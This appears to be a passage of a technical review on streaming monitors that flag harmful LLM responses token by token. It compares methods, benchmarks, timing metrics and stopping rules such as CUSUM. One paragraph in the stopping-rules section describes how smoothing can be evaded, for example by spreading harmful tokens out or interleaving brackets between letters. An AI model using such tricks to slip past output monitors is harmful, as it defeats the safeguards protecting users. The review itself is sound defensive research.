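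The update gate u_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the same inputs. If an entry of the state is 0.2 and its proposed new value is 0.9, a gate of 0.1 moves the entry to 0.27 and a gate of 0.8 moves it to 0.76. The state can therefore change immediately in response to strong evidence but barely change on ambiguous tokens. A final linear layer turns the state into a harm score.

The researchers motivate this design with a differential equation, but it is nearly identical to a gated recurrent unit, a standard network for sequences. Their one addition pushes the state further in the direction it has just moved. In use, this extra push is 1/2048 of the movement, so it can have little effect.

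### Harmless first, harmful last

The training data have one label per response. The loss has three parts:

loss = L_anchor + λ_1·L_change + λ_2·L_fall

L_anchor is the average cross-entropy on the first ten and last ten tokens. The first ten get the label "harmless" in every response, even a harmful one, and the last ten get the label of the response. L_change is the average absolute difference between neighbouring scores, and L_fall is the average size of the falls. In the pesticide answer, tokens 1 to 10 are labelled 0 and tokens 391 to 400 are labelled 1. The 380 tokens between them have no label, but the loss is lower when the scores have few changes and no falls.

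The table applies this to a six-token response that becomes harmful at token 4. For simplicity, it uses two anchor tokens at each end, takes probabilities as scores and sets both λs to 1.

| Scores | Anchors | Changes | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (on time) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 (early) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 (late) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.27 |
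| 0.9 throughout | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 (falls back) | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

Unlike the pooling rules, this loss penalises a monitor for a high score at the first token of a harmful response. But if the score never falls, the loss doesn't depend on where it rises between the anchors, because its changes always add up to the last score minus the first. A rise at token 11 of the pesticide answer has the same loss as a rise at token 251, so again only harmless responses with similar openings can train the monitor to raise its score later.

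In the paper's text, the third term penalises falls in the harm score, but in the printed formula it penalises rises. This discrepancy matters less than it seems to, because total rises minus total falls always equals the last score minus the first, and the anchors largely fix those two scores.

### A response that breaks the assumption

Suppose a user pastes half of a poison recipe and asks the model to repeat and complete it. The response begins by quoting the recipe, then refuses to continue. Kimi-K2, the labelling model, could label this response harmful or harmless, because it is told to count dangerous instructions as harmful and an explicit refusal as harmless.

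If the exchange is labeled "harmful", the loss trains the monitor to score the first ten tokens of the recipe as harmless and the refusal as harmful. Scoring the refusal as harmful is defensible if the score covers everything so far, but if the internal state no longer holds any trace of the recipe, the monitor can only learn that refusals are harmful. If the exchange is labeled "harmless", the loss trains the monitor to give low, flat scores throughout the recipe.

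Li, Wu and colleagues used Kimi-K2 to mark the first harmful word in each sample, and it fell within the first ten positions in only 1.25% of samples. In Lenin and colleagues' data, harm starts at the first token in about 98% of unsafe responses. The two datasets contain different responses and also define the start of harm differently, since Lenin and colleagues mark where the whole unsafe span begins, not its first harmful word. By their definition, the "harmless" anchor would be wrong for nearly every harmful response in their data.

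### How well Kelp detects harm

The StreamGuardBench benchmark tests each monitor on responses from the model it protects, since that is the text the monitor would see in use. To build its 268,000 exchanges, the researchers had ten open models answer prompts from four safety datasets. Kimi-K2 labelled most of the responses, after agreeing with human labels 97% of the time in a trial.

The table gives F1 scores on Qwen3-8B responses when one high-scoring token is enough to flag a response. The first row can be calculated from the share of harmful responses in each test set.

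| Monitor | WildGuard prompts | S-Eval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every response | 28.3 | 69.5 |
| ShieldHead | 33.1 | 72.9 |
| Simple probe, last-token label | 49.8 | 78.4 |
| Simple probe, Kelp's loss | 41.2 | 85.3 |
| Kelp's state, last-token label | 50.9 | 90.1 |
| Kelp | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on the same data | 88.8 | 79.3 |

On the WildGuard prompts, neither the state nor the loss improves the score much on its own, but together they raise it by more than 30 points. The version with the state and a last-token label scored 84.3 on complete responses, so its problem was stray high scores earlier in the responses.

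The paper's headline result is that Kelp beats an earlier probe by 15.61 points on average across four datasets. On the two datasets with images, that probe's F1 is exactly what it would get by flagging everything. Kelp beats RoBERTa, a small text classifier trained on the same data, by about 4 points on average.

The results on FineHarm are better evidence for Kelp. Without the word labels that the Streaming Content Monitor trains on, Kelp reached a macro F1 of 97.6, compared with the monitor's 97.5. It caught 99.1% of harmful responses and flagged 3.6% of harmless ones.

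Wei and colleagues got much weaker results when they retrained Kelp on models not tuned to follow instructions. On the WildGuard part of StreamGuardBench, its F1 was 60.1 with Qwen3-8B and 73.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. Kelp may depend on what instruction and safety training add to the activations, though differences in the reimplementation could also explain the drop.

### Targets from the monitor's own earlier scores

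Kelp's assumption is the same for every response. Wei and colleagues object to this and let their monitor, ADTGuard, propose a different onset for each one. They save its scores from the previous pass through the training data, keep only the rises and rescale them to add up to 1. The running total c_t becomes part of the next target for a harmful response:

target_t = β + (1 - β)·c_t

Suppose the saved scores for five tokens are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The rises are 0.2 and 0.6, so c_t is 0, 0, 0.25, 1 and 1. In the first pass β is 1, so every token's target is the exchange's label. β then falls to 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0, when the targets equal c_t.

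On the S-Eval prompts, this reduced the number of harmless responses flagged from 137 to 38, but missed harmful ones rose from 10 to 31. The method can't correct a monitor whose scores rise in the wrong place, because the next targets will rise there too. Rescaling can also turn a tiny rise, say from 0.01 to 0.02, into a full step from 0 to 1 if it is the only rise. The experiments measured whether the monitor flagged each response, but not when.

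### Reading features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations at a token as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a very long list. It learns to reconstruct the activations as accurately as possible using only a few features at a time, which requires no safety labels. Many features respond to a single recognisable concept, as Mallagundla and Patel (2026) explain in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*.

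*NExT-Guard* uses these features to turn a full-response classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, into a streaming monitor. For each labelled exchange, the researchers record the highest activation that each feature reaches anywhere in the text. They then score feature j by how well this maximum separates harmful from harmless exchanges:

s_j = (mean in harmful - mean in harmless) / (standard deviation in harmful + standard deviation in harmless)

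If a feature's maximum averages 4 in harmful exchanges and 1 in harmless ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, its score s_j is 1.5. A feature with the same difference in means but standard deviations of 4 and 2 scores only 0.5. The researchers keep roughly the 32 highest-scoring features. To score a token, the monitor multiplies each of these features' activations by the feature's s_j and adds the results. If the two example features have activations of 2 and 1 at some token, they contribute 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5.

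The method uses the exchange labels to select features and set their weights, so it is a simple linear classifier fitted by formula. The paper calls it "training-free", which is true only in the sense that no detector is trained by gradient descent. The method also inherits maximum pooling's assumption that one strong activation is enough to make an exchange harmful. The paper describes the autoencoder as publicly available in one place and as newly trained on the safety classifier in another.

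The classifier has already learned about harm from labelled training data, so the researchers also tried an ordinary Qwen3-8B. With features from its middle or late layers, F1 stayed between about 80 and 85. This supports their claim that a model's activations separate harmful concepts even without safety-classifier training.

The comparison with supervised streaming monitors looks impressive on average (F1 on responses):

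| Monitor | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 63.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 |

NExT-Guard's whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, and on the other two datasets it is on average 1.6 points behind the Qwen monitor. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen monitor scores 61.7 on SafeRLHF in this comparison but about 90 in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, so the two tests must differ in their samples or labels. NExT-Guard's features were selected using the training parts of public safety datasets. If SafeRLHF was among them, the features may reflect that dataset's standard of harm, which would give NExT-Guard an advantage.

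*NExT-Guard* concludes that exchange-level labels are enough, and one of its side experiments is consistent with this. The researchers labeled a token harmful if its exchange was harmful and one of the three most predictive features was active. A classifier trained on these token labels averaged 82.0, slightly below the simple weighted sum.

It is less clear whether the autoencoder is necessary. Mallagundla and Patel review studies with conflicting results on whether its sparse features work better than raw activations. In their own experiments, detectors on raw activations matched those on sparse features only when they were several times larger. But the detectors were trained with a topic label for every token, so the result doesn't show that sparse features help find where harm begins without token labels.

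### Letting the monitor correct its labels

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adds a small neural network to the last layer of the monitored model. It trains this network on 37,976 exchanges, each with one label for the prompt and another for the response. The loss applies these labels at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the response, and adds a separate term for all tokens.

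The token labels start as copies of the label for the prompt or response. During training, the method keeps a prototype for each class, a running average of the activations of tokens that the monitor most confidently assigns to that class. A token's similarity to the two prototypes gives a new estimate, which the method mixes into the old label:

new label = κ·old label + (1 - κ)·estimate

Here κ falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training. Suppose the advice about gloves has a copied label of 1 and an estimate of 0.2. At κ = 0.5, its label drops to 0.6. The paper describes a single pass through the data, which would correct each token's label only once, so a copied "harmful" label could never fall below 0.5.

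The corrections still helped. Average F1 on complete responses was 80.0 without any token term, 79.7 with uncorrected copies and 81.7 with corrected labels.

### Does the score rise at the onset?

| | Kelp | NExT-Guard | ShieldHead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | One per response | One per exchange | One per prompt, one per response |
| Access to the monitored model | Activations | Text is enough when a separate classifier supplies the features | Activations |
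| Added cost per token | 0.4 ms, about 2% | One step of an 8-billion-parameter classifier, plus the autoencoder | 0.4 ms, under 1% |
| Evidence on timing | Token-level AUROC in an outside re-run | Position of flags in 300 responses | Token-level F1 on 30 exchanges |

ShieldHead has the weakest evidence. Xuan and colleagues had annotators label 2,694 tokens, counting every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe. ShieldHead's F1 was 84.7%, but 1,745 of the tokens were unsafe, so calling every token unsafe would have scored 78.6%.

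NExT-Guard did better on the 300 annotated responses that two supervised monitors tended to flag too early. The distribution of its flags was similar in shape and peak to that of the first explicitly harmful tokens. This similarity is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the flag was close to the onset in any particular response. The researchers had also picked responses in which the harm was easy to locate.

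A monitor also shouldn't react merely because the prompt is harmful. ShieldHead's training data help with this because 12,946 of its harmful prompts have harmless responses and 8,356 have harmful ones, so the prompt alone can't predict the labels. But the first few words of a response often reveal whether the model is refusing or complying, so a monitor can learn that difference without learning when harm begins. Subtracting the prompt's activations, as the residual head in *AERIC* does, may not help much either. On a test set of dialogues, adding that head raised the AUROC only from 0.699 to 0.714.

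The *SingProbe Technical Report* tested this most directly by re-running Kelp's loss alongside others, using the same data, base model and network for each. Its benchmarks include harmful answers with long safe openings, as well as refusals of harmful prompts. Kelp's loss was the best at classifying whole responses, with an average AUROC of 99.1%. At separating harmless from harmful tokens it scored 91.9%, below both plain label copying (92.3%) and the softmax-weighted loss (94.8%), as one would expect from a loss that doesn't distinguish an early rise from one at the onset of harm. However, the re-run did not include Kelp's recurrent state, and in the original experiments the loss worked well only with it.

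## How are accuracy and timeliness measured, and what gap remains?

In *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, an early attempt to measure how soon harm becomes recognisable, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) cut off each of 50 unsafe outputs after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three people and automatic judges then assessed the pieces. "Unsafe" covered false answers, toxic text and code that failed its tests. From the first quarter alone, the people recognised about 88% of the false answers and 71% of the toxic texts, and the automatic judges recognised 64% and 78%. Code was much harder to judge, and even after seeing three-quarters of each program, the people called only 15% of the programs unsafe and were undecided about the rest.

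The pilot has two weaknesses that recur in later benchmarks. Every output was unsafe, so a judge who called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The researchers also counted from the start of the output and did not mark where the problem began. In the example they print, the first sentence already claims that the Sun's position at birth has a major impact on personality, so a judge could call the output unsafe without reading further.

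### Two monitors with the same F1

Most studies turn a streaming monitor's scores into one verdict per exchange. *NExT-Guard*, for instance, counts a response as unsafe if the monitor flags it at any time. F1 is then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the position of the flag appears nowhere in it.

Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges, and two monitors each flag 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Both have 90% precision and 90% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.90. Suppose also that every harmful response is a variant of the pesticide answer, with instructions from token 251 to token 350 and then 50 tokens of closing warnings. The first harmful sentence ends at token 270. The quick monitor flags at token 260. The slow one flags at token 360, when the user already has the complete instructions. The table adds a jumpy monitor with the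 same F1, which flags at token 20, during the advice about gloves.

| | Quick | Slow | Jumpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of the response seen at the flag | 65% | 90% | 5% |
| Detection delay | 9 tokens | 109 tokens | -231 tokens |
| Intervention | On time | Late | On time |
| Harmful tokens shown | 9 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The Streaming Content Monitor's figure of 18% measures the share of the response seen before the flag. The jumpy monitor does best on this measure. The result also depends heavily on the test set, since a perfectly timed flag comes 63% of the way through the pesticide answer but at the start of a response that opens with harm. *SentGuard* reports a similar measure, the share of harmful responses flagged within the first k sentences, which also counts from the start of the response.

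The labels "on time", "late" and "missed" come from *Predict, Don't React*, which counts a flag as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence containing the onset. The researchers chose the end because such sentences usually begin with neutral words. They set no limit on how early a flag can come, so the jumpy monitor's flag also counts as on time.

Detection delay distinguishes all three monitors, but its average can mislead. Delay can be measured only for harmful responses that the monitor flags, so a monitor that misses the difficult ones may have a shorter average. Early and late flags also cancel out, so a monitor that flags half the responses 100 tokens early and the other half 100 tokens late has an average delay of zero. The spread of delays is more informative if it is reported with the share of harmful responses missed.

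### What QwenGuardTest can test

Much of the published evidence on timing comes from the response-location part of QwenGuardTest, which contains 813 unsafe responses in which annotators marked the first unsafe sentence. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team chose sentences over tokens because annotators seldom agree on a single token.

*Predict, Don't React* notes that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses. Because all 813 responses are unsafe, precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall (R), as 2R/(1 + R). The Qwen monitor's recall of 92.1% therefore gives an F1 of 95.9, and StreamGuard's 95.1% gives 97.5. A monitor that flagged every response at its first token would have a perfect F1 and would always be on time.

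Only the other 9%, about 73 responses, have a sentence before the marked one, where a monitor could flag too early. Two published figures give a rough estimate of how often the Qwen monitors did so. The Qwen team counted only flags inside the marked sentence and got about 86%. *Predict, Don't React* also counted earlier flags and got between 87.9% and 91.0%, depending on the monitor's size and setting. The difference is 15 to 41 responses. If the two evaluations are otherwise comparable, which is uncertain, the monitors flagged too early in between a fifth and just over half of the 73 responses.

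### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

If nearly every harmful response in a corpus is harmful from its first token, a monitor can score well by judging only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues observed this in the first version of their monitor, HaloGuard 2.0, which handled only 13.9% of their matched pairs correctly. They found the same reliance on the prompt on ordinary benchmarks. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first response token, the score was 0.59 for harmless responses that the monitor would wrongly flag and 0.24 for the others. One token carries almost no information about an answer, so the difference must come from the prompt.

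In one experiment, the researchers increased the amount of harmless data by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding matching harmful ones. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the monitor had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

They then built a second training set from the first version's errors on their own development data and six public benchmarks, discarding cases where they thought the benchmark's label was wrong or reflected a different policy. The remaining errors included flags triggered by the prompt, innocent uses of words like "crack" and "shoot", and responses that refuse and then comply. They generated 106,043 new responses based on these types of error. Every safe response is paired with a harmful one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. About half of the harmful responses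 open with safe text, compared with 2.2% in the first training set. Because the researchers generated the safe and harmful parts separately, they know where the harm begins. Tokens within 16 positions of that point count three times as much as others in the training loss.

One model writes both twins. In an earlier attempt, different models wrote them, and the share of correctly handled pairs jumped from 13.9% to 88% while F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the monitor had partly learned to recognise which model wrote the text. A matched-pair test can therefore have a shortcut too, so a high score on it doesn't prove that a monitor detects harm.

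The researchers trained a copy of the first monitor on the new data, averaged its weights with the original's, and released the result. Average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains, 17.4 and 13.0 points, came on XSTest and WildGuardTest, which contain many safe answers to alarming prompts. Relying less on the prompt should help most with such answers, although the researchers had also mined those two benchmarks for errors. On WildGuardTest, the released monitor still misses 30.1% of harmful responses, slightly more than the first version.

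In an earlier round of the work, the copy trained on the new data had a benchmark F1 of 76.3 and caught 72.6% of the onsets in the matched-pair set. Averaging the weights raised F1 to 81.0 but lowered the share of onsets caught to 47.6%. A provider that chose between these two monitors by F1 would pick the one that is much worse at catching harm partway through a response. Even the 72.6% is probably too high, because the same process generated the test pairs and the new training data.

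### Tests that a prompt classifier would fail

A fair test needs exchanges whose prompts don't reveal whether the answer is harmful. SingStreamBench, which the *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces, has 210 such exchanges checked by hand and a larger version with 2,428. Besides ordinary exchanges, it contains:

- harmful requests with safe refusals;
- safe openings, taken from other responses, that continue safely;
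- harmful answers that begin with background information or a disclaimer;
- harmful exchanges with a long background text before the question;
- prompts that combine one harmful question with one to three harmless ones, so that harmless answers come before the harmful one.

To find where harm begins, a language model checks each response from the start, adding one sentence at a time, and stops at the first prefix it labels unsafe. This matches the monitor's task better than checking sentences in isolation.

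The Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter streaming monitor did worse on SingStreamBench's hand-checked exchanges than on FineHarm, Li and colleagues' dataset. Its AUROC fell from 99.3% to 96.2% for whole responses and from 95.5% to 86.8% for single tokens. The token figures aren't strictly comparable, since FineHarm marks individual words and SingStreamBench marks everything from the onset of harm onward. Still, one would expect the larger drop on tokens if the monitor is better at detecting harmful exchanges than at locating where the harm begins.

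Testing a classifier on prompts alone shows how much of its score does not depend on the response. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts, and an automatic judge found 3.66% of the 41,944 responses harmful. They trained five classifiers on complete exchanges and then tested them with and without the response. Four of the five had an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.70 with the response, so most of their score was available before the response began. The fifth, based on Llama Guard 3, had an F1 of 0.13 from the prompt alone and 0.81 with the response. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better than any of these, but the researchers did not train one.

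However, the prompt alone doesn't determine whether a response will be harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. A monitor that uses only the prompt fails on every matched pair, because it gives both members the same score.

### Errors per token and errors per exchange

Suppose a monitor wrongly scores one harmless token in 10,000 above its threshold. If the errors are independent, it would interrupt 26% of harmless 3,000-token exchanges (1 − 0.9999^3000). To interrupt only 0.1% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one token in three million.

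Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so wrong scores tend to come in runs, and each run interrupts an exchange only once. If the average run is L tokens long, an exchange of 3,000 tokens contains 0.3/L runs on average, and the share of harmless exchanges flagged is roughly 1 - exp(-0.3/L).

| Average length of a run | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 26% |
| 10 tokens | 3% |
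| 100 tokens | 0.3% |
| The whole exchange | 0.01% |

All four rows are consistent with the same error rate per token, so a provider has to set the limit per exchange and count flagged exchanges, using conversations as long as the real ones. Correlated errors also concentrate false alarms on particular users. If a microbiologist's vocabulary sets off the monitor, most of their conversations may end early while the average false-alarm rate over all users stays low.

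*SentGuard* measures the right quantity, the share of safe responses that a monitor flags at any prefix. Its dataset includes the model's reasoning before the answer. On complete responses from this dataset, the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter full-response classifier had an F1 of 95.3, but when the researchers ran it on growing prefixes, it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses at some point. WildGuard, another full-response classifier, had an F1 of 95.4 and flagged 45.2%.

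The result also depends on which harmless exchanges go into the test. The Qwen team's streaming monitor of the same size flagged 12.6% of the safe responses in that dataset. On five collections of everyday questions, such as school mathematics and programming exercises, it flagged about 0.06%, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report*. Test size matters too, because a monitor that flags none of n harmless exchanges could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Confirming a rate of 0.1% or lower therefore takes about 3,000 exchanges without a false alarm, and XSTest has only 368 harmless responses.

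### How large is the gap?

The Qwen team trained both a full-response classifier and a streaming monitor at each of three sizes, so its results can help show how streaming affects accuracy. The table gives F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, with "controversial" responses counted as unsafe.

| Benchmark | Full response | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.2 | 85.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 70.5 | 64.6 |
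| BeaverTails | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| XSTest | 92.1 | 87.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.9 | 77.0 |
| Average | 83.6 | 80.4 |

The gap averages about three points, and SafeRLHF and XSTest account for more than half of it. The gap varies across tests. On eight benchmarks in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the same two models are 1.2 points apart. On the Qwen team's test of reasoning text, the 4-billion-parameter streaming monitor scored higher than its full-response counterpart, 85.4 to 84.0.

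Missing token labels don't explain this three-point gap, because the streaming monitor was trained with token labels that the team made from rollouts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the gap to partial context and to the classification layer that streaming requires. By the last token, the streaming monitor has read the whole response and can still flag it, but it can't withdraw an earlier flag. Partial context should therefore mainly cause extra false alarms, on responses that later text would have shown to be harmless. If the streaming monitor also misses more harmful responses than the full-response classifier at a similar threshold, the likelier cause is a weaker classifier.

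Measuring the accuracy lost by judging an unfinished response requires testing the same classifier on different amounts of text. Mishra and colleagues did this with their five classifiers, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no threshold. With the first 30% of each response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response results. The one based on Llama Guard rose from about 0.05 with no response to 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 with the full response. The classifiers had trained only on complete responses, so the missing text probably accounts for only part of the remaining gap. However, the researchers scored each response at fixed points instead of running a monitor that could flag it at any of them, so their figures omit the false alarms that build up over a response.

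A more direct experiment would compare a single streaming monitor's verdict at the last token with its verdict when a flag at any token counts. The version of Kelp trained only on last tokens comes close to this test, but its F1 falls from 84.3 to 50.9 mostly because that training never constrained the scores at earlier tokens.

Measuring the effect of missing token labels requires comparing monitors that see the same prefixes but learn from different labels. The best comparison for accuracy is by Li and colleagues, who found that word labels raised F1 by 2.5 points over copied exchange labels with the same model and loss. The best for timing is the pilot in *Run One, Get Two*, where labels that followed a teacher's onsets cut the median delay from 25 tokens to 5 without improving detection. Both provide limited evidence, and because they used automatic labels, accurate human labels might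 help more. Together, they suggest that missing token labels reduce accuracy by a few points at most and affect timing more.

*SentGuard* compares the Qwen team's full-response classifier and streaming monitor on prefixes, but the comparison can't show which labels were better because the two models were at different points on the trade-off between false alarms and early detection. On WildGuardTest, the full-response classifier caught 64.1% of harmful responses within the first sentence, against 33.8% for the streaming monitor, but it also flagged more safe responses, 7.9% against 4.0%.

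HaloGuard 2.0 suggests that a streaming monitor can score as well as a full-response classifier. With 0.8 billion parameters, it matches the 83.6 average of the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter full-response classifier. Its average is 83.3 when Lenin and colleagues choose its thresholds on one half of each benchmark and test on the other. HaloGuard leads every other model in their comparison on HarmBench and SafeRLHF, but trails the best model by 3.6 to 9.3 points on the other four benchmarks.

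Differences of two or three points are also small compared with the disagreement over labels. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of the monitor, they judged only two-thirds to be real mistakes. The rest came from wrong benchmark labels or from a different policy on what counts as harmful. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the two human annotators judged complete responses and disagreed on 7.4% of them.

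## When should the monitor stop a response, and what does waiting cost?

A monitor scores every token, and the provider needs a rule for when to stop the response based on those scores. Stopping at the first high score is fastest, but one odd word can end a harmless answer. The provider can instead wait for more evidence, but the user keeps reading in the meantime unless the provider holds the text back.

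### Rules that wait

The simplest precaution is to require two high scores in a row, as the Qwen team's monitor and StreamGuard do. The Streaming Content Monitor instead stops once k tokens anywhere in the response have scored high, with k = 4 in its final version. The remaining rules smooth the logits before comparing them with the threshold. One averages the latest 16 logits, and the other keeps an exponential moving average:

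s_t = 0.1·z_t + 0.9·s_(t-1)

Suppose the logit is -4 on every harmless token and jumps to +4 when the harmful content begins, and the threshold is +2. After n harmful tokens, the 16-token mean is -4 + n/2, which reaches +2 when n = 12. The moving average is 4 - 8·0.9^n, which passes +2 at the 14th harmful token, rising from 1.97 to 2.17. The table also shows how high the logit of a single harmless token would have to be to stop the response by itself.

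| Rule | Harmful tokens needed for a flag | Logit at which one stray token causes a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Single crossing | 1 | 2 |
| Two consecutive crossings | 2 | Never |
| Four crossings in total | 4 | Never |
| 16-token mean | 12 | 92 |
| Moving average, weight 0.1 | 14 | 56 |
| 16-token mean, then moving average | 22 | 114 |

The last row shows the combination that He and colleagues use. Its delay is 22 tokens, less than the sum of the two separate delays (12 + 14 = 26), because the moving average starts to rise as soon as the first harmful token enters the window, without waiting for the mean to reach +2. With a threshold of 0, the separate delays are 8 and 7 tokens and the combined delay is 16, slightly more than their sum. The average ages of the evidence do add up exactly. The logits in a 16-token mean are on average 7.5 tokens old and those in the moving average 9 tokens old,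 so the combined score reflects evidence that is on average 16.5 tokens old.

At 50 tokens a second, 22 tokens take less than half a second, but they make about 16 words, enough for an ingredient and a quantity. Detection takes longer when the evidence is weaker. If the logit rose only to 2.5, the mean would need 15 harmful tokens and the moving average would need 25.

Smoothing can also miss a short passage. Eleven tokens at +4, surrounded by harmless text, never bring the 16-token mean up to +2. An attacker might exploit this by spreading the harmful tokens out. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that has the model put a pair of brackets between every two letters of its answer. If the monitor scored the letters at +4 and the brackets at -4, the mean would stay near 0, although a monitor that uses the earlier text might well score the brackets high too.

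The counting rules have a different weakness, in that they are more likely to stop a harmless response if it is long. The table shows the share of harmless responses each rule would stop if each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold.

| Rule | 400 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single crossing | 33% | 95% |
| Two consecutive crossings | 0.04% | 0.3% |
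| Four crossings in total | 0.08% | 35% |

The total count never goes down, so stray scores accumulate over the whole response until there are four. A provider that uses this rule for long answers should probably count only recent tokens. Requiring two in a row looks excellent here only because the example assumes that errors are independent. Real errors tend to come in runs, and any run of two or more tokens satisfies the rule.

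### Quickest change detection

Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, in settings such as monitoring a production line. In their problem, observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another distribution afterwards. The aim is to detect the change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that without this limit, the best rule is to announce a change at the first observation.

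*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a shift in an average. One way of running a detector finds the change 60 samples late, and the other raises a false alarm at sample 112.

The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field. It keeps a running total W of the evidence for a change:

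W_t = max(0, W_(t-1) + log[f_1(z_t)/f_0(z_t)])

Here f_0(z) is the probability density of score z before the change, and f_1(z) is its density afterwards. The total W rises when a score is more typical of harmful text and falls, though never below zero, when a score is more typical of harmless text. The monitor flags the response when W reaches a threshold a.

Suppose the logits vary around -4 before the onset and around +4 after it, in both cases following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. The logarithm then simplifies to z/2. In this run, harm begins at token 6:

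| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z | -5 | -2 | 3 | -6 | -1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Evidence z/2 | -2.5 | -1 | 1.5 | -3 | -0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total W | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

With a = 5, CUSUM flags the response at token 8, the third harmful token. The weak score at token 7 delays the flag, but CUSUM keeps the evidence from token 6. A rule that requires two consecutive logits above 2 restarts its count at token 7 and flags the response at token 9. With a = 1, CUSUM raises a false alarm at token 3, as does a rule that stops at the first logit above 2.

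*Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) credits George Moustakides with proving that no rule has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM for the same limit on false alarms. The same paper gives the delay as roughly the threshold divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. In this example the divergence is 2 in either direction, so each harmful token adds 2 to the evidence on average, and reaching a threshold of a takes about a/2 tokens.

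Raising the alarm threshold a makes false alarms rarer much faster than it lengthens the delay. For independent observations, the average time until a false alarm is at least e^a tokens. This bound is 148 tokens at a = 5 and 3.3 million at a = 15. The second figure means at most about one false alarm in a thousand harmless exchanges of 3,000 tokens, with a delay of seven or eight tokens. Under these assumptions, each additional token of delay makes false alarms about seven times rarer.

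### Two distributions that the labels don't provide

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that the standard theory takes both distributions as given. Labels for whole exchanges provide at most one of them. Every token in a harmless exchange is harmless, so a researcher can estimate f_0 from those exchanges. But f_1 is the distribution of scores after the onset, and a "harmful" label doesn't show where in the exchange the onset is.

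Estimating f_1 from all the tokens in harmful exchanges would produce a mixture of the harmful and harmless distributions. If those exchanges resemble the pesticide answer, with 250 harmless tokens and 150 harmful ones, a logit of +4 in the example above would add 1.2 to the total instead of 2, and a logit of -4 would subtract 0.4 instead of 2. Harmless text would therefore take much longer to cancel out a stray high score. Knowing the proportions would make it possible to separate the mixture, but they depend on the missing onsets. The estimate of f_0 is doubtful too, since a harmless opening after an alarming prompt probably scores higher than ordinary harmless text.

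Even with marked onsets, the method fits streaming monitors imperfectly. Basic CUSUM adds up evidence as though observations were independent, but the logit at token 300 already reflects all 300 tokens, so adding it to the logit at token 299 counts most of the evidence twice. *Quickest Change Detection* covers dependent observations and describes rules whose delay approaches the theoretical minimum as false alarms become rare, but those rules need a model of how each score depends on the earlier ones. The theory also assumes that the change is permanent, while a probe's scores may fall again when a recipe ends and closing warnings begin.

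A provider can still use CUSUM, or any of the simpler rules, without knowing the distributions. It can run the rule on harmless exchanges and raise the threshold until few enough of them are flagged, which requires only exchange-level labels. To measure the rule's delay at that threshold, the provider also needs some harmful responses with marked onsets, but a few hundred may be enough. Without the distributions, CUSUM no longer guarantees the shortest possible delay, which was most of the reason to prefer it to a moving average.

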